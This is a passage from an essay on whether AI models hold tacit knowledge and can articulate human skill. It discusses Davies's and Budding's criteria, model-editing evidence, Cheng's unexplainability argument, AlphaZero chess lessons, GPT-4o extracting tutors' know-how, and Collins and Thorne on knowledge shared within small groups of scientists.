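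His argument needs only the weak reading of Polanyi. It holds as long as neither the cleaner nor a programmer has worked out how she recognises a dirty plate, even if someone eventually could. A worker's inability to state the rules is not enough to protect a job, as self-balancing bicycles show.

Autor described two ways around the obstacle. One is to simplify the surroundings so that the task requires fewer judgements, as warehouses do when robots bring shelves to human packers along marked routes. The other is machine learning, in which programmers supply examples of the task instead of rules. To sort chicks, they could collect photographs of beads, each labelled with the chick's sex, and a program would adjust the numbers in a neural network until its answers matched the labels. The programmers would not need to know that male beads bulge. In 2014 Autor had doubts about how much machine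 learning could achieve, but in a 2024 essay he accepted that AI can master tasks from examples without explicit instructions.

The change makes developers depend less on experts explaining themselves and more on having enough recorded cases and a way to check the answers. Rare types remain a problem, because a network may be trained on few examples of them. Hatcheries can at least check any label by cutting the chick open and looking at its sex organs, as sexers do when they disagree. Developers have no such check on whether it was kind to leave a party to comfort a friend. They can ask people to judge, but an AI model that learns from those judgments will also learn any mistakes in them.

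## Do trained AI models hold tacit knowledge, and can they put ours into words?

Suppose programmers have trained a neural network to sort chicks by sex from photographs as accurately as a professional. Its skill is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. If it has ten million weights, they would fill 20,000 pages at 500 to a page, and a few more pages could explain the arithmetic. The document would be complete, since anyone who typed it into a computer would have a machine that sorts chicks. But a hatchery manager could read all of it without learning that the genital bead bulges in male chicks.

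She could do the network's calculations herself. If the network uses each weight once per photograph, and she does one multiplication a second, day and night, the first chick would take her 116 days. She would get the right answer without learning anything about chicks.

The weights codify the skill in a form that a machine can execute but a person cannot learn from. It is less clear whether they describe the skill. They specify exactly what the network calculates, but someone looking for a description of chick sexing wants to know which features matter, in words they already understand. Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet provides this for the common types and takes about a minute to read.

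A human sexer's knowledge is hard to state partly because nobody has written it down. Nobody can state what the network knows either, even though that knowledge is already recorded in its weights. It seems natural to call the network's knowledge tacit. Polanyi was writing about people, but in 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of tacit knowledge that could also apply to machines.

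### Davies's conditions

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as an expert system does. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits. For example, if all the cats in a set of pictures have pointed ears and slit pupils, a network that recognises them conforms to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, whichever feature it uses. Tacit knowledge requires something inside the system to produce the behaviour in the way the rule describes, even though the system stores no statement of the rule.

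Two simple programs illustrate what Davies had in mind. Both correctly complete three sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. Program A stores each sentence with its answer. Program B picks out the landmark's name and passes it to a single component that supplies the city. Nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers alone. But if a programmer changes one of A's stored answers from "Paris" to "Rome", the other two stay the same, whereas making the same change in B's component changes all three answers.

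Davies set three conditions:

1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something, as "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" do.
2. Causal systematicity: inputs that follow the same pattern of meaning go through a common mechanism, as in program B.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs share a physical property that makes the system send them through that mechanism. In program B, this is the string of letters "Eiffel Tower".

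He thought neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity, and its pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". He argued that there could be no common mechanism without a shared property to trigger it.

Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She therefore requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. This seems reasonable. A coin machine likewise accepts worn coins of slightly different weights, as long as they fall within a set range.

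Closeness makes a common mechanism possible but doesn't show that one exists. For evidence of one, Budding relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted the activity inside a language model until it got a fact wrong, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the right answer. Next they altered the weights in those parts to change the fact. In Budding's example, after an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged, as they would in program B.

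Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, and others changed answers they should not have. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the search had located the fact, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where the language model stores that fact. It still suggests that the model's processing passes through the edited place, so the paraphrases probably share at least some of that processing.

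Even if Budding is right, this knowledge is tacit only on the weak reading of Polanyi, where an observer could state what the performer can't. She distinguishes a rule that people need special tools to find from a structure that nobody could describe in words even in principle, and leaves open whether networks contain any such structures. The Eiffel Tower is also an easy case, because the researchers knew the fact before they looked for it. In the chick network, researchers would have had to look for a bulge without knowing that shape mattered. Budding also sets aside the question of whether a network has "knowledge", a word people usually reserve for beliefs and concepts that a network may not have.

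### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

A more radical view is that the most important things a language model can do are beyond explanation. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
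3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But history has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the language model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a language model's value lies in exactly the part that no such rules can capture.

The appeal to history is the weak point, because it concerns the expert systems that people managed to write, usually with hundreds or thousands of rules, and reveals little about what a larger set could do. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, accepts inputs of up to ten words and always gives the same answer to the same input. It has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs. A set with one rule for each input, of the form "if the input is this, answer that", would reproduce the model's answers exactly, and every rule would be readable.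 Only the number of rules would stop people from writing or reading the whole set. If "readable" instead means that a person could take in the whole set, Cheng may well be right that no such set exists for a language model. But the failure of expert systems doesn't prove this, since many were already too big for anyone to take in.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Even if no set of rules covers everything a language model does, the part that rules do cover may still have value. Programs that calculate taxes from written rules, for example, are quite valuable.

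Cheng extends the claim to human skill. Cheng thinks tacit knowledge is hard to write down because of its structure, whereas the usual view, as Cheng describes it, is that there is too much of it. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has pushed. These factors all change continuously and affect one another. Rules are discrete, so Cheng argues that no number of them could capture the skill.

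The self-balancing bicycle is a counterexample. Its lean and steering continuously affect each other, yet engineers can write a one-line rule for controlling it. A formula made of separate symbols can evidently describe a continuous relationship, even though Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools. A language model's weights are also finite strings of digits, which a digital computer processes in separate steps. If discrete symbols could not capture a skill of this kind, language models could not have one.

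Even if-then rules could approximate Cook Ding's skill. Cheng lists seven things that determine the best cut, including the wear on the blade and the direction of the muscle fibres. If a rule-writer divided each into ten levels, there would be ten million combinations, and with twenty levels there would be 1.28 billion. A cook's hand has limited precision, so beyond some point finer rules would make no difference. The difficulty is again the number of rules, which Cheng had ruled out as the explanation. Cheng also accepts that, in theory, a thick enough manual could cover every case, which is hard to reconcile with a structural barrier.

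Cheng also argues that a language model could not explain itself, citing Kurt Gödel for the claim that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, and a program can print its own complete text. Writing such a program is a common exercise for programmers.

Despite these objections, an incomplete explanation of an AI model can be useful. An explanation short enough to be useful will probably leave something out, and Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. But people rarely need an explanation that never fails. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, which happened to be on every picture of a horse in its training data. "It relies on the watermark" leaves out nearly everything the classifier does, but a developer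 who reads it knows that the classifier could fail on pictures from other sources. Cheng agrees that partial explanations like this have scientific value and can make AI safer.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People can also learn from an AI model when nobody has found rules for what it does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and looked for directions that went with plans of several moves. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from example positions and if it scored well for novelty:

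novelty = error when rebuilding the concept from human games − error when rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games

The score is positive if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games reproduce the concept more accurately than the patterns in human games do. It compares how the network represents two sets of games, so a high score doesn't prove that no human player ever had the idea.

These concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them by example. Four of the world's strongest grandmasters each tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those positions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

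| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, where "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. That is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster got only one more answer right, and there was no control group. The new positions may have been easier, or the players may have got used to AlphaZero's tendency to play surprising moves. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learnt.

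In one lesson position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The advanced pawn later left Black's king exposed. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster wrote that AlphaZero's move was "clever as it provokes h6" (h6 is the square where the pawn lands). The player tested on this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

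So a person did put a little of what was in the weights into words. Schut and colleagues chose players of this strength partly because such players could generalise from examples without a new vocabulary. A beginner could study the same moves without realising that the pawn mattered.

### Extracting what tutors know

Language models may be able to put skilled people's tacit knowledge into words by studying what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with maths tutoring. They used 700 conversations between tutors and children in the first five grades of school, which Wang and colleagues had published in 2024. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert teachers had added the replies they would have given. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these to the language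 model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps.

For comparison, they used a framework that Wang and colleagues had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write two more sets of steps, one without seeing any conversations and one that used the conversations but had to have three steps, like the experts' framework.

They first tested each text by having GPT-4o use it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. Then 456 people recruited online, with no experience of tutoring maths, each studied one of the texts or none and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

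| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from conversations did better than the experts' framework, by 0.25 points for GPT-4o (p = 0.004) and 0.52 points for the novices (p < 0.01). Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since experts seem to do things they leave out when they describe their work.

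The experts' framework is a fairly weak comparison, however. It lists seven kinds of error, eleven strategies and eleven intentions, which makes 847 combinations, with no advice on which to choose. The text from the conversations lists eight things to do, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. Most of its advantage with novices came from the marks for caring, where it led by 0.82 points, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60% of the replies from novices who read this text began with a phrase like "Good try", compared with about 40% from those who read the steps that GPT-4o wrote without conversations.

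An expert could surely have said "praise the attempt first" if asked for a page of advice to beginners, and teachers had already published similar advice. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips from two university and college websites on correcting students, its replies scored about as well overall as when it was given the extracted text. Replies based on the extracted text scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so that text may have contained something more specific to teaching arithmetic. The researchers did not give the general tips to novices.

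The marks may also be a poor measure of teaching skill. Eight experienced tutors marked a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Scores from a second language model, Grok, followed much the same pattern. If novices score as well as expert teachers after a few minutes' reading, either the text conveys most of the experts' skill or the marks miss much of it. The study did not measure whether children learnt anything.

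The text also relies on what its reader already knows. In one conversation, a child says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. The first step is to identify the mistake, but the text doesn't explain how to infer the child's reasoning from the answer 99. A tutor who can't do that will have trouble clarifying the right concept or choosing a good question. The adults in the study could at least do primary-school arithmetic and knew how to reassure a child. In terms of c = R(e, b), the extracted text e was useful partly because the reader's background b already included these abilities.

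Cho and colleagues found that a weaker language model, Claude 3 Haiku, replied no better with the steps it had extracted from the conversations than with no guidance, and worse than with the experts' framework. They conclude that both extracting and applying this knowledge require a capable language model. But Claude 3 Haiku wrote the steps, used them and marked the results, so the weakness could be in any of these tasks. Giving it the steps that GPT-4o wrote would help to show whether the problem lies in the steps it wrote or in how it uses them. If its replies still didn't improve, the eight steps would be more like reminders for an already competent tutor than a record of what makes a tutor competent.

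The study is still a better test than one with invented experts, such as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, a language model questioned a company's employees, played by other language models, about a table of data. It usually recovered the full description, but the employees' knowledge consisted of facts that anyone could have stated.

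### Knowledge that stays in the group

GPT-4o could extract only what the transcripts contained. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that some of the most important scientific knowledge never gets into such records, because small groups of experts share it mainly by talking.

Their example comes from a 2014 study by Collins. He sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detector design. One of them said that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of them chose to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper read like a typical crank's attack on relativity. Collins adds that the physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention.

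Collins and Thorne count nearly all of this as collective tacit knowledge, which a scientist acquires by joining the group. Language models learn mainly from text and don't attend the conversations, so they should do well where scientists have reached a written consensus and badly at the frontier, where little has been published. Collins and Thorne asked 18 language models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them rejected the idea. The literature has settled that question, but it may contain no reply to a new attack on a detector.

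A machine could easily check several of the physicists' reasons in a database, though, such as whether an author has few publications or a journal's contributors mostly cite one another. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone. But they reply that statistics of this kind would exclude every radical idea, while physicists will briefly consider even a wild claim from someone they respect, as they did when Joe Weber claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. That is a real difference, but Weber's reputation is partly documented. A direct test would be to give language models a mixture of fringe papers and unusual but respectable ones, all so new that nobody has discussed them in print, and compare their choices with the physicists'.

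Collins and Thorne also concede that they can imagine a language model joining the physicists' conversations and picking up their understanding, as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model, like Collins, would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also warn that learning from uncontrolled speech would be dangerous, because science depends on limiting who takes part. But if better access and a more structured education would supply what the model lacks, nothing about the knowledge itself prevents machines from acquiring it.

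Collins and Thorne are less cautious about reasoning. In 2023 Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors, and later language models solved it. Collins and Thorne attribute the later success to what people had written in the meantime, or to corrections by the developers, and they deny that language models reason any better than before. Their denial is hard to test with a famous puzzle, because the solution may well be in the training data.

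New mathematics is a better test. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Somebody found the counterexample in July 2026 with the AI model Fable, and a short calculation can verify it. Fable learnt its mathematics from people's writing, but that writing can't have contained an answer nobody had yet found. This is the strongest reply to Collins and Thorne's view that language models are good at searching the literature but not at original thought.

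The aftermath of such discoveries is more favourable to Collins and Thorne. Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that problems solved with AI often lead to few seminars, collaborations or newcomers to the field, and that the people who prompted the solution may be unable to answer questions about it. They call such a result "rootless", meaning that anyone can check it but no person has the tacit knowledge to teach it or build on it. Tao's observation is an impression rather than a count. He has also already written an explanation of the counterexample, so people can acquire this tacit knowledge later.

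Chuma and colleagues also discuss systems in which a neural network proposes proof steps and a separate program checks them. The checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but the judgement about which steps were worth trying stays in the network's weights. The physicists made a similar judgement when they put the professor's paper aside, but they could give Collins some of their reasons.
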